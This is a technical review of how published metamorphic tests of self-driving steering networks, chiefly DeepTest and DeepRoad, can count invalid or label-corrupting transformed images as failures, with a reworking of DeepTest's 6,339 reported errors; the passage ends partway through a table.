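# False failure reports from invalid inputs in published tests of deep neural networks

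## How a transformed image becomes a reported driving failure

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples instead of from hand-written rules. Some of these networks steer cars. Testing them requires more varied road images than a recording crew can easily collect, so researchers have built tools that alter a recorded image, for example by rotating it or adding fog, and report a failure when the network's steering changes too much. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) presented an early tool of this kind, and *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) followed with one that generates rain and snow. Both papers reported thousands of failures.

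Some of these reports are false, in that they show no fault in the network, either because the altered image could not occur on a road or because the correct steering angle changed along with the image. Anyone using a published failure count as evidence about a car needs to know how many of the failures are false.

### Steering models and the Udacity data

An end-to-end steering model converts camera images into a steering command, with no separate stages for finding lanes or planning a path. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes NVIDIA's DAVE-2, a model that later designs borrowed from. The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving and paired single video frames with the driver's steering command at that moment. The command is one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so driving straight gives zero. During training,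 the network computes a command for a frame, and an algorithm adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 weights to reduce the squared difference from the driver's command. The team never explicitly trained the network to find the edges of a road. On a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, the trained network steered by itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

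The early testing tools ran on models entered in a public contest. Udacity (2016), an online education company, released driving data while building an open-source self-driving car, and its second challenge asked teams to predict a human driver's steering angle from the images. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) reports 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. The training frames come from five videos totaling 28 minutes. Zhang and colleagues list the weather in all the Udacity images they used as sunny, so a tester who wants images of these roads in rain or snow has to create them.

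The contest scored entries by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and recorded angles over all frames. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) gives final scores of 0.0512 for the winner and 0.056 for the runner-up, Rambo. By comparison, one badly trained network in Du and colleagues' experiments scored 0.19, which they describe as little better than predicting "straight ahead" for every frame.

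Tian and colleagues tested Rambo along with Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed third and sixth. Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other models, Autumn and Rwightman. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) included Chauffeur and Epoch when they tried newer image generators in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. Much of the evidence therefore comes from tests of a handful of designs from 2016.

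These models differ in how many frames they use at a time. Epoch uses one, Rambo uses the differences among three consecutive frames, and Chauffeur uses features from the previous 100. For Rambo and Chauffeur, a tester who alters one frame has to alter the neighbouring frames consistently, or the model receives a jump between frames that no camera would record.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

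To call an output wrong, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct. For a recorded frame, the human driver's steering angle can serve as a rough oracle. It is only rough because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a car can safely tolerate small variations, so there is usually no single correct angle. A newly made image has no recorded driver's angle. Nobody has a rule that gives the right angle for every possible image, because such a rule would have to describe fully how people drive.

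Labelling new images by hand is possible but slow. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) cites a driving benchmark in which high-quality annotation took more than 90 minutes per image, though such annotation is more work than recording a steering angle. Software testers call the lack of a practical way to determine the correct output the oracle problem.

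Metamorphic testing lets a tester find faults without knowing the correct output for any individual input, a point *PSALM* (2025) stresses with a longer example. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) credits the method to Tsong Yueh Chen in the late 1990s. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The usual illustration is the sine function, which *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) works through. Suppose a program returns 0.4695 for sin(28°). Few people could say offhand whether that is right. But the sine repeats every 360°, so the program must return the same value for sin(388°). If it does not, it is faulty, though the tester still cannot tell which of the two values is wrong.

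A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when someone alters the input in a specified way. For example, sin(−x) = −sin(x), so changing the sign of the input must change the sign of the output.

*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* defines a metamorphic relation as a *necessary* property of the function that the program implements. A violation proves a fault only if every correct program must obey the relation. A faulty program can still obey it. For example, a program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies both sine relations, and a steering model that always points straight ahead would pass every test that requires only unchanged steering.

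For driving, the relation is that the model should steer the same way when the same road is shown in rain. Zhang and colleagues write this as f(τ(i)) = f(i), where f is the model, i is any recorded image and τ is any transformation in a chosen set. Unlike the repetition of the sine, which is a theorem, this relation is a judgement about roads and weather, and in practice also about the software that draws the rain. It can hold for most images and fail for some, and a violation on an image where it fails is not evidence of a fault in the model.

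### One image through the pipeline

In an example with invented numbers, a testing tool adds rain to a sunny frame of a gentle right-hand bend. The sunny frame is the seed image, and the rainy version is the transformed image. The model predicts a steering angle of 4° to the right for the seed image and 17° to the right for the transformed image, a difference of 13°. The tool reports a failure if the difference exceeds its tolerance, so with a tolerance of 10° it counts this pair as a failure. In general, the tool reports a failure when |f(τ(i)) − f(i)| > ε, where f is the model, τ is the transformation, i is the seed image and ε is the tolerance.

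Zhang and colleagues compare the two predictions in this way. Tian and colleagues check the second prediction against the human driver's angle for the seed image, with a tolerance based on the model's ordinary error. The choice matters when the model is wrong on the sunny seed image and right on the rainy version. Comparing the two predictions then still produces a failure report, although the model's error is on the sunny image.

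This is an offline test, which scores predictions on recorded images without letting the model drive. In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs steer a real or simulated vehicle and so change the next image. An offline test cannot show whether a 13° error lasting one frame would carry a car out of its lane.

The report shows a genuine fault, meaning wrong behaviour on a valid input, only if several conditions hold. One is that the transformed image is realistic, meaning that the vehicle's camera could have recorded it in some real situation. Woodlief and colleagues define this condition precisely. They treat a test case as a sensor reading paired with its correct interpretation, and the reading *conforms* if a sensor could have acquired it from some configuration of the real world. They call a failing test on a nonconforming reading "likely a false-positive", a failure that would not occur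 in the real world.

The definition includes configurations that are rare or have not happened yet, so an overturned car across the lane conforms. It also includes the qualifier "likely". A model that fails on an impossible image may well have a weakness that a possible image would also expose, but somebody has to find that possible image before the weakness counts as shown.

It is hard to judge by eye whether a transformed image is realistic. *AutoMT* (2025), a recent tool that runs the same kind of pipeline with language models, had people rate 118 of its transformed driving scenes, and 64.5% were rated above "neutral". The raters agreed only moderately more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

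The transformation must also leave the correct steering output unchanged. Adding light rain to an image of a gentle bend probably does, but rotating the image may not. Tian and colleagues concede that after a 30° rotation, the correct output is hard to define automatically. People who train steering models have long accounted for this. When Bojarski and colleagues shifted and rotated images to enlarge their training set, they also changed the steering label to the command that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds.

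The last step is to set the tolerance. Tests with too tight a tolerance count harmless variation in steering as failures, while too loose a tolerance makes them miss real faults. The images don't determine the right value, and the choice can greatly change the number of reported failures. In DeepRoad's rainy scenes, Chauffeur's reported failures fell from 710 at a tolerance of 10° to 71 at 40°.

### Realistic, label-preserving and in-distribution

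An invalid input is a test input that is unrealistic, or whose assumed correct answer is wrong. Many papers add a third criterion for validity, closeness to the training data, and some use it instead of the other two. In practice, an input can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

A transformed image can be realistic and still not preserve the correct answer. For example, a camera can record the same bend under snow, but the correct steering angle may differ. Baresi and colleagues left out transformations that change the driving action, such as changing a sunny road to a snowy one, because lower friction might call for a different steering angle on the same road. A transformation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. By their reasoning, adding snow may not be label-preserving, but DeepRoad's relation for snow assumes that it is.

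In the reverse case, the image becomes unrealistic but the correct answer stays the same. A bright square pasted into the sky above the bend doesn't change the correct steering, though no camera would have recorded the scene. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, make the same point about a digitally modified image of a dog, which people may still recognise as an animal however unreal it looks.

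An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to build a validator, a program that accepts or rejects test inputs. It measures how far an image lies from a sample of training images. At one threshold, it rejected all of the rainy frames and 85% of the snowy ones. Those frames came from real videos, so they were realistic but unlike the sunny training set. Rejecting them may be sensible in a moving car, where the system could hand control to the driver. In testing, however, it would remove the conditions that the tester wanted to try.

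Resemblance to the training data does not guarantee that a transformed image's original label is still correct either. Mirroring an image of an empty right-hand bend turns it into a left-hand bend, so the correct steering angle changes sign. Du and colleagues trained their networks on mirrored frames, so such an image is in-distribution for those networks.

Researchers define validity differently. For Riccio and Tonella, an input is valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the input domain. Dola (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, uses a generative model, a network that has learned what the data look like, to decide whether an input is valid. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, first describe valid inputs as those within the expected distribution, then judge each pair of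 images by whether the second is a legitimate modification of the first.

Whether an image counts as invalid depends on how validity is defined, as one of Ghobari and colleagues' examples shows. They describe a photograph of a power-grid site with synthetic snow so thick that even an expert could not spot a defect, and they class it as invalid. The image is invalid because nobody can label it. It might count as valid under a definition based on realism alone, because a real blizzard could produce much the same picture.

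Ghobari and colleagues note that invalid inputs produce spurious errors and use up testing time that might have exposed real ones. Testing can therefore produce a long list of failures and still miss a real fault.

### What "false positive" means

The phrase "false positive" has at least two meanings in this literature. Tian and colleagues use it for a reported failure where the model's output was safe, and Woodlief and colleagues use it similarly. A plainer term is "false failure report", which means a reported failure that does not show a fault in the model.

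Baresi and colleagues built a validator for generated road images and took "valid" as the positive class, so their false positive is an invalid image that the validator accepts. Human judges reached a clear verdict on 87 image pairs, and three of these were false positives, which gives the paper's figure of 3%. The comparison did not involve a driving model, so the 3% is not an estimate of how many reported failures are false. An invalid image that the validator accepts leads to a false failure report only if the model's steering then breaks the metamorphic relation.

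The term "false alarm" also needs care. In Riccio and Tonella's account of SelfOracle, a validator that looks for anomalies, it means that the validator rejects a valid input. A false failure report involves the opposite mistake, which is treating an invalid input as valid.

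## How DeepTest counted 6,339 erroneous behaviours

DeepTest reported 6,339 failures, which its paper calls "erroneous behaviours", in Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, three steering models from the Udacity contest. Tian and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to rebuild the total and see what it depends on. About two thirds of the failures come from one model tested on images with synthetic fog.

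### The transformed images

DeepTest has nine transformations. Seven are simple: shifting, enlarging, shearing (slanting sideways), rotating or blurring the image, and changing its contrast or brightness. The other two add fog and rain by combining Adobe Photoshop filters. DeepTest also has a guided search, which combines simple transformations and keeps an image if it activates neurons that earlier images did not.

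Each simple transformation has ten settings. The guided search used different ranges of settings, at least in the script that Tian and colleagues released for Chauffeur.

| Transformation | Simple tests | Guided search, Chauffeur script |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, right and down | 10 to 100 pixels | −50 to 49 pixels |
| Scale | 1.5 to 6 times | 0.5 to 1.9 times |
| Shear factor | −1.0 to −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.4 |
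| Rotation | 3° to 30° | −30° to 29° |
| Contrast (multiplies each pixel value) | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Brightness (adds to each pixel value) | 10 to 100 | −21 to 20 |
| Blur | ten filters | ten filters |

Some of these settings change the image drastically. A shear factor of −1.0 moves the bottom row of a 640-by-480-pixel frame sideways by three quarters of the frame's width relative to the top row. A contrast factor of 0.1 turns white nearly black. Tian and colleagues expect steering to stay the same under any lighting or weather, but under shifts, rotations and similar changes they expect this only when the setting is small. The count therefore needs some way to exclude failures at larger settings of those changes.

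The scaling test has a different problem, because the released script enlarges the whole frame without cropping it. Chauffeur's preprocessing then shrinks every frame to 320 by 240 pixels, which restores almost the same picture. Epoch's preprocessing cuts the top 200 rows off every frame, whatever its size, so an enlarged frame keeps more sky than the model normally sees. DeepTest reports ten failures from scaling for Epoch and none for Chauffeur. If the counted tests used the same code, those ten may come from the cropping and be little evidence of how Epoch would handle a real camera.

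### The relation and its tolerance

DeepTest reports a failure when a model's output does not satisfy

(label − prediction)² ≤ λ × MSE

The label is the human driver's steering angle for the seed image, and the prediction is the model's output for the transformed image. MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the driver's angles on the original images. The tester chooses the multiplier λ, which is 5 for the count of 6,339.

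Taking the square root of both sides gives the tolerance, √(λ × MSE). Tian and colleagues list an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur, so with λ = 5 the tolerance is √0.3, or about 0.55. They describe a steering scale from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for the car's maximum of 25°, so the tolerance is about 13.7°.

The tolerance grows with the model's error. It is 12.5° for Rambo, which has a listed MSE of 0.05, and 17.7° for Epoch, which has 0.10. The test is therefore most lenient for the least accurate of the three models. That model also has the fewest reported failures, so we cannot use the counts to rank the models by safety.

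The comparison with the driver's angle also means that a model can fail because it was already wrong on the seed image. Some of these failures are inevitable. If a model's errors were normally distributed around zero, about 2.5% of unaltered frames would break the relation at λ = 5, and about 32% would at λ = 1. The paper does not report how many unaltered frames break it, which would have been a useful baseline.

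The averages are somewhat reassuring. Images that broke the relation had a mean squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for the seed images they came from. Tian and colleagues take this gap as a sign of faulty behaviour. The 0.41 is weak evidence, since the relation picks out images with large errors. The 0.035 is more informative because it is lower than the ordinary error of all three models, so on average the models steered well on these seed images before anyone altered them.

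### Mean squared errors or their square roots

The 13.7° tolerance depends on 0.06 being a mean squared error. But the Udacity contest scored entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of mean squared error, so 0.06 is probably a root-mean-square error.

The contest scores suggest that the values Tian and colleagues list as "reported MSE" are root-mean-square errors. Rambo's final score was a root-mean-square error of 0.056, which rounds to the 0.06 they list. Chauffeur came third and Epoch sixth, with listed values of 0.06 and 0.08. Du and colleagues calculated that a root-mean-square error of 0.0709 would have taken fourth place and 0.1123 tenth, so the listed values fit the contest's ranking if they are read as root-mean-square errors.

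A model that always predicts a steering angle of zero provides a second check. Du and colleagues found that its root-mean-square error on the test frames is 0.2076, which is a mean squared error of about 0.043. A model with a true mean squared error of 0.06 would be less accurate than that, so it could hardly have come third.

Tian and colleagues also took their own measurements of the models' errors on HMB_3, a separate Udacity recording, and got 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. These are close to the contest values, so they are probably root-mean-square errors too, but the match does not prove it because the two recordings have different bends.

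If 0.06 is the root mean squared error, the mean squared error is 0.0036, and Chauffeur's tolerance at λ = 5 is √(5 × 0.0036) × 25°, or about 3.4°. Rambo's falls to 2.8° and Epoch's to 5.6°. But if DeepTest's code used the root in the relation where the square belongs, Chauffeur's tolerance would still be 13.7°.

A 13.7° error is more than half of the car's maximum steering angle, but a 3.4° error could be ordinary variation between drivers. An error of 3.4° is also well below the 10° to 40° at which Zhang and colleagues counted DeepRoad's failures.

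The conversion to degrees is uncertain because the script that Tian and colleagues released for preparing HMB_3 saves the recorded steering-wheel angle without dividing it by 25. If those values are in radians, the two tolerances for Chauffeur are about 31° and 8° at the steering wheel, and much less at the front wheels, which turn only a fraction of a degree for each degree at the steering wheel. When citing the count, it is safer to give the tolerance as λ = 5 and treat any figure in degrees as an estimate.

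### A filter that depends on the tested model

To reduce false positives from strong rotations and similar changes, Tian and colleagues counted failures from a simple transformation only if

|MSE of transformed images − MSE of original images| ≤ ε

DeepTest runs the model on images altered by one transformation at one setting, such as rotation by 6°. If the model's average error against the original images' labels stays within ε of its error on the unaltered images, DeepTest counts the failures at that setting. Otherwise it discards all of them. The count of 6,339 uses ε = 0.03.

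The reasoning is that if a transformation changed the correct angle in most images, a good model would follow the change, so its outputs would move away from the old labels and its average error would rise. But the average error also rises when the transformation leaves the correct angle unchanged and the model handles it badly. If a model steers wrongly on most images that are slightly too bright, for example, the filter removes a serious, genuine fault from the count.

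The check can also pass a setting that makes the old labels wrong. If a model mostly ignores a shift in the road's position, it keeps steering close to the old labels, so its average error stays low and the setting passes. On the few images where the model does respond to the shift, the tool can then report correct steering as a failure.

The filter also limits how often a model can fail at any setting that passes. If the listed values are mean squared errors, Chauffeur's average squared error on the transformed images can be at most 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. Each reported failure has a squared error above 0.3, so if more than 30% of the images failed, those failures alone would push the average above 0.09. If the listed values are root mean squared errors, the same argument gives a limit of 45%. Either way, the filter keeps settings at which the model fails occasionally and removes those at which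 it fails most of the time.

Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog, rain or the guided search, which together supply 6,009 of the 6,339 reports, or 95%. They reasoned that fog and rain should not change the correct steering, and that the tester cannot single out and remove one transformation from a guided-search image because each image combines several.

Fog would probably have failed the filter. In a later experiment in the same paper, Epoch's error was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 on foggy ones. That difference of 0.08 is larger than every ε that Tian and colleagues tried (0.01 to 0.05). Rain raised the error to 0.13, which is right at the limit for ε = 0.03.

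The guided search on Rambo would also have failed. It produced 864 images, and 666 of the counted reports came from them, a failure rate of 77% if both figures refer to the same set of images. That would exceed the ceiling for Rambo, which is 32% if the listed errors are mean squared errors and 51% if they are root mean squared errors.

None of this shows that the fog reports are false. A model that cannot drive in fog would also have a high average error on foggy images, and the filter would then have hidden the paper's most important result. The exemption makes sense if the synthetic fog accurately represents real fog. Somebody has to check that by judging the images without considering how the model steered on them.

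### Where the 6,339 reports come from

At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, the counts that Tian and colleagues give for each model add up as follows.

| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

In the version published at the 2018 International Conference on Software Engineering, the running text mistakenly swaps the figures for fog and rain and gives 821 for the guided search. The tables give 4,448 for fog, 741 for rain and 820 for the guided search, and only these figures produce the stated total.

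Tests of the Rambo model on images with added fog produced 4,112 of the 6,339 reports, or 65%. The other two models together had only 336 reports in fog. In rain, however, Chauffeur had 650 reports and Rambo had 27. Saying that DeepTest found thousands of failures in three driving models is accurate but leaves out how unevenly the reports are spread across models and weather conditions. The 4,112 reports may also share a single cause, either in Rambo or in the software that added the fog, in which case they would amount to one finding repeated thousands of times.

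The paper does not state how many foggy or rainy images each model received, so failure rates cannot be calculated from these counts. Rambo may have failed on nearly every foggy image or on only a small fraction of them. Rates can be calculated for the guided search, where the number of generated images is known. Chauffeur failed on 89 of 254 (35%) and Epoch on 65 of 221 (29%), again assuming that the reports come from those images.

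The total also depends heavily on λ. The next table shows Chauffeur's tolerance under both interpretations of its listed error, with ε fixed at 0.03.

| λ | Tolerance if 0.06 is the mean square | Tolerance if 0.06 is the root | Simple | Fog | Rain | Guided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 1.5° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
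| 5 | 13.7° | 3.4° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 16.2° | 4.0° | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 4.7° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the total number of reports by a factor of more than eleven. Simple transformations produce 59% of the reports at λ = 1 but almost none at λ = 10, where fog produces 81%. Most failures on simple transformations were therefore close to the tolerance, while many of those in fog were far beyond it. This makes the fog reports more credible in one respect, because they are not a by-product of a tight tolerance, but it doesn't show whether the foggy images were realistic.

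The choice of ε matters much less. At λ = 5, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the number of simple reports from 95 to 641, which raises the total only from 6,104 to 6,650. The published table's count of 4,884 simple reports for λ = 4 and ε = 0.05 must be wrong, because it is higher than the 3,376 at λ = 3, and a looser tolerance can never produce more failures. It looks like a copying error, since the fog column of that row has the same number. The error does not affect the 6,339.

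Tian and colleagues present λ and ε as settings that let a developer balance false positives against missed faults. That is reasonable for a developer looking for images worth examining, but a published count cannot be interpreted without the settings used to produce it. The paper does not explain why λ = 5 is the right choice for safety.

The tests were offline, so they cannot show that an erroneous behaviour would have led to a crash. Tian and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that many of these behaviours "lead to potentially fatal crashes".

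### The authors' manual check

Tian and colleagues also checked the reported failures by hand and found 130 false positives: 27 from simple transformations, 46 from the guided search, 23 from rain and 34 from fog. These false positives make up about 2% of the 6,339, and the paper describes their number as low.

The 2% is an average over groups of very different sizes. Rambo's fog reports make up 4,112 of the 6,339, and the authors rejected only 28 of them, or 0.7%. They rejected 102 of the other 2,227, or 4.6%. The rate was 8% for simple transformations, 6% for the guided search and 3% for rain. For Rambo in rain, they rejected 11 of 27 reports. There is little reason to expect the 2% to hold for another model or another kind of image.

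The simple transformations had the highest rate of false positives even though they were the only group that had passed through the filter. One explanation is the kind of error the check was looking for. The paper describes its two sample false positives as cases where DeepTest reported an error "while the model's output is indeed safe". One is a shifted image given to Epoch and the other is a sheared image given to Rambo. Both transformations move the road within the frame, so a person looking at the image can see that a different steering angle is acceptable. The check could therefore catch reports in which the assumed correct answer was wrong.

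As Tian and colleagues describe their check, it covered only whether the steering was safe, not whether the image was realistic. If a foggy image showed no road at all and the model steered hard to the left, a reviewer would judge the steering unsafe and the report would stay in the count, even though the same reviewer might reject the image if asked whether a car's camera could have recorded it. Elsewhere in the paper, Tian and colleagues concede that their rain and fog images may not be exactly reproducible in reality, because of factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops.

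Subtracting the 130 leaves 6,209 reports in which the authors judged the steering unsafe. Some of these may not be genuine faults, because their images may be too unrealistic to be valid. The 2% is better read as the share of reports that failed one test of validity. The share that would fail the other test, realism, is unknown.

Tian and colleagues, who also built the tool, call their procedure "subjective and approximate". They say that all the authors reviewed the images and agreed on the false positives, but they do not give a written rule for what counts as safe or say how often they disagreed at first. An outsider therefore could not repeat the check and expect to find the same 130 false positives, though this does not make the result wrong.

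The uncertainty about the tolerance also affects how believable it is that 98% of the reported outputs were unsafe. If a report required an error of at least 13.7°, that figure is easy to believe. If 3.4° was enough, the reviewers must have treated many fairly small deviations as dangerous, and a more lenient reviewer could have rejected far more of the reports.

### Retraining on synthetic fog and rain

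One defence of DeepTest is that synthetic images are useful even when they are not perfectly realistic, because training on them improves the model. Tian and colleagues tested this on Epoch. They made foggy and rainy versions of the images from the HMB_3 recording and retrained the model on its original training data plus a random 66% of the synthetic images. They measured its error on the remaining 34% and on the unaltered versions of those images.

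| Test images | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Synthetic rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The paper calls these errors mean squared errors, though the doubt about that label applies here too. Its claim that retraining can improve accuracy by up to 46% is based on the drop from 0.13 to 0.07. The retrained model did better on images with synthetic fog and rain and no worse on ordinary images, which is a good result for a developer who wants a model that tolerates more kinds of images.

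The improvement is much weaker evidence about real weather. The same software added the fog to both the training and test images, so the model could have improved by learning what that particular fog looked like. The experiment used no images of real fog or rain.

The random split is a further problem, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. Each camera recorded about 20 frames a second, based on Du and colleagues' figures for the Udacity training videos. With a random 66% of frames in the training set, about 88% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour there. The training set could also contain the rainy version of a frame whose foggy version, with the same steering label, was in the test set. The model may therefore have learned this stretch of road in addition to how to steer in fog.

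After retraining, Epoch's error was lower on rainy images (0.07) than on the unaltered ones (0.09), which fits this suspicion. Rain should not make a road easier to read, but a model trained on rainy pictures of these same bends could well do better on them. A fairer test would hold out a whole recording and compare the result with a model retrained on unaltered HMB_3 images for the same length of time. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the synthetic weather.

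Training on altered images does not always help, either. The benefit depends on which images the developer adds and how the training goes. Du and colleagues trained the same network design with three levels of alteration. With only mirroring and cropping, the root-mean-square error on held-out frames was 0.09. It was 0.10 with small rotations, shifts and brightness changes added, and 0.19 with rotations of up to 30°, large shadows and stronger changes. They suggest that the network may have needed longer training to cope with such drastic changes, so the result does not settle whether heavy alteration can help.

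The first author's doctoral thesis, *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (Tian, 2021), states the retraining result more strongly than the 2018 paper. It refers to retraining "these self-driving car models" and concludes that the bugs "can be fixed after retraining". The 2018 paper reports the experiment only for Epoch, which had 135 of the 4,448 fog reports. It gives average errors but not how many of those 135 failures disappeared. The retraining results do not include Rambo, which had 4,112 of the fog reports.

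A lower error after retraining also cannot show that the original reports were genuine. A network can learn to steer correctly on images that no camera would record, provided that they show enough of the road and are labelled consistently. For example, retraining on frames overlaid with a purple grid would probably reduce the error on such frames, but the earlier failures on them would still be little evidence of how the car behaves on a road.

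## Transformations that change the correct steering angle

DeepTest checks the steering angle predicted for every transformed image against the angle that a human driver chose for the seed image. This is reasonable for blur or a mild change in brightness, because the road stays in the same place in the frame. Shifting, enlarging, shearing or rotating an image moves the road and can cause label corruption, where the driver's angle is no longer correct for the new image.

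With the settings that produced 6,339 failure reports, Tian and colleagues list 102 from four transformations: 56 from shifts, 23 from shear, 13 from rotation and 10 from enlargement. Another 820 came from the guided search, which mixes these four with other transformations. Label corruption could therefore affect at most 922 reports, about 15% of the total, and it cannot explain the much larger number from fog and rain.

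False positives may be common among the 102 reports from the four transformations that move the road. Tian and colleagues found 27 false positives among the reports from simple transformations, but do not say which transformations produced them. Both of their printed examples came from these four. If all 27 did, then 26% of the 102 reports were false, compared with 8% for simple transformations as a whole.

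### How each change moves the road

Mirroring is the clearest case because it reverses the correct angle, although DeepTest does not use it. If a bend needs 4° of steering to the right, the mirrored bend needs 4° to the left, so a test that kept the old label would record an 8° error for a perfect answer. Whether the old label becomes wrong also depends on the frame, since on a straight road the correct angle is zero before and after mirroring.

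A sideways shift that moves every pixel by the same distance resembles a change of heading, as if the car had turned slightly on the spot. If the car had instead moved across its lane, the nearby road would move a long way across the frame while the horizon hardly moved. Pomerleau took account of this in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* when making off-centre views for ALVINN, an early network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The software shifted pixels near the bottom of the image more than those near the top.

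DeepTest shifts the road and horizon sideways together, so the car appears to point away from the road, and a good driver would steer back towards it. The tool also shifts the image down by the same number of pixels, which resembles tilting the camera upwards. This downward shift pushes the nearest stretch of road out of the frame, but it should not change the correct steering angle.

Enlarging an image resembles fitting a longer lens. The car has not moved, so the driver's steering angle is still right for anyone who knows about the enlargement. But a steering model receives only the image, and an enlarged image of one road can look like an ordinary image of another. On flat ground, a point at distance Z appears below the horizon by an amount proportional to 1/Z. If the tester enlarges the image s times around the point where a straight road meets the horizon, a point on the road at distance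 Z seems to be at Z/s, while sideways distances in metres stay the same. A bend of radius R shifts the road sideways by about Z²/(2R) at distance Z. After enlargement, the same shift appears at Z/s, so the bend seems to have a radius of R/s².

The smallest enlargement in DeepTest's simple tests is 1.5 times, which would make a bend look 2.25 times as tight. A bend that needs 4° of steering would look like one that needs about 9°. The correct angle is still 4° if the tester wants the picture to represent the same road through a new lens, but about 9° if it represents a new road. This ambiguity largely doesn't affect Chauffeur, because its preprocessing shrinks the enlarged frame back to the usual size.

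Shear slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its distance from the top of the frame. On a flat road, the result looks as if the car had turned and moved to one side, because the horizon shifts and the nearby road shifts further. Trees, poles and other cars also lean over, which neither movement would cause. Even at the mildest factor, −0.1, a horizon halfway down a 480-row frame shifts by 24 pixels.

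Rotation in DeepTest turns the picture as if the camera had tipped sideways. A few degrees could come from a crooked mount or from the car leaning in a bend. Du and colleagues kept the old label when they rotated training frames, reasoning that the model should not depend on the camera's orientation. This is reasonable for a slightly crooked camera, but a 30° rotation matches no normal driving view. The recorded steering angle still applies if the camera has come loose on a level car, but it is no guide if the car itself is tipping over. Rotation also moves the road within the picture. Turning a 480-row frame by 30° about its centre moves the middle of the bottom row 120 pixels sideways.

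Tian and colleagues concede that a tester cannot easily define the correct output for an image rotated by 30° "without knowing its contents". The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the other geometric changes, because how much the correct steering angle changes depends on what the frame shows.

### A 100-pixel shift worked through

An example with assumed values shows how large the correction can be. Suppose a frame is 640 pixels wide and covers a 60° field of view, and the car's wheelbase (the distance between its front and rear axles) is 2.8 m. The car is on a straight, level road, so the driver's steering angle for the seed image is zero. DeepTest's largest shift moves the image by 100 pixels.

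The first step converts pixels to degrees. Half the frame, 320 pixels, covers 30°, which gives the camera a focal length of 320 / tan 30°, or about 554 pixels. A 100-pixel shift at the centre of the frame then corresponds to a heading change of arctan(100/554), or about 10°.

The second step finds the steering angle that brings the car back. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, used a simple model called pure pursuit, in which the car follows an arc to a point on the road a fixed distance ahead. In terms of the front wheels, the angle is

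δ = arctan(2L sin α / l)

where L is the wheelbase, α is the heading error and l is the look-ahead distance. With a look-ahead of 10 m, the arc has a radius of about 28 m and the front wheels must turn by about 5.7°. A perfect driver would steer 5.7° on the shifted image, and DeepTest would compare that with the old label of zero.

Whether DeepTest would report this driver as failing depends on the tolerance and on the unit of the labels. On the scale where 1 stands for 25°, the tolerance for Chauffeur at λ = 5 is 13.7° if the listed error is a mean square and 3.4° if it is a root mean square. A sample of Udacity data posted by the GitHub user olivercameron (2016) includes steering values such as 0.005236 and 0.144862, which are 0.3° and 8.3° in radians. If DeepTest compared angles in that form, the tolerance applies to the steering wheel, which in a typical car must turn about 15° for each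 degree at the front wheels.

The correction also depends on the look-ahead distance. Pomerleau found that stable steering needed a look-ahead equal to the distance the vehicle covers in two to three seconds, so ten metres suits a speed of only 12 to 18 km/h. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 32 m in 2.3 seconds, and with that look-ahead the correction for a 100-pixel shift falls to 1.8°. Measurements of human drivers that Pomerleau cites suggest a similar figure. At 50 km/h, people responded to a 1° heading error with an arc of 719 to 970 m radius, which is about 0.2° at the front wheels. Scaled to a 10° error, that gives roughly 2°, although people may not respond in proportion to so large an error.

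The next table lists which of DeepTest's ten shifts (10 to 100 pixels) would make it report a perfect driver as failing, using Chauffeur's tolerance at λ = 5.

| Unit of the labels | Meaning of the listed error | Tolerance at the front wheels | Failing shifts, 10 m look-ahead | Failing shifts, 32 m look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stands for 25° | Mean square | 13.7° | None | None |
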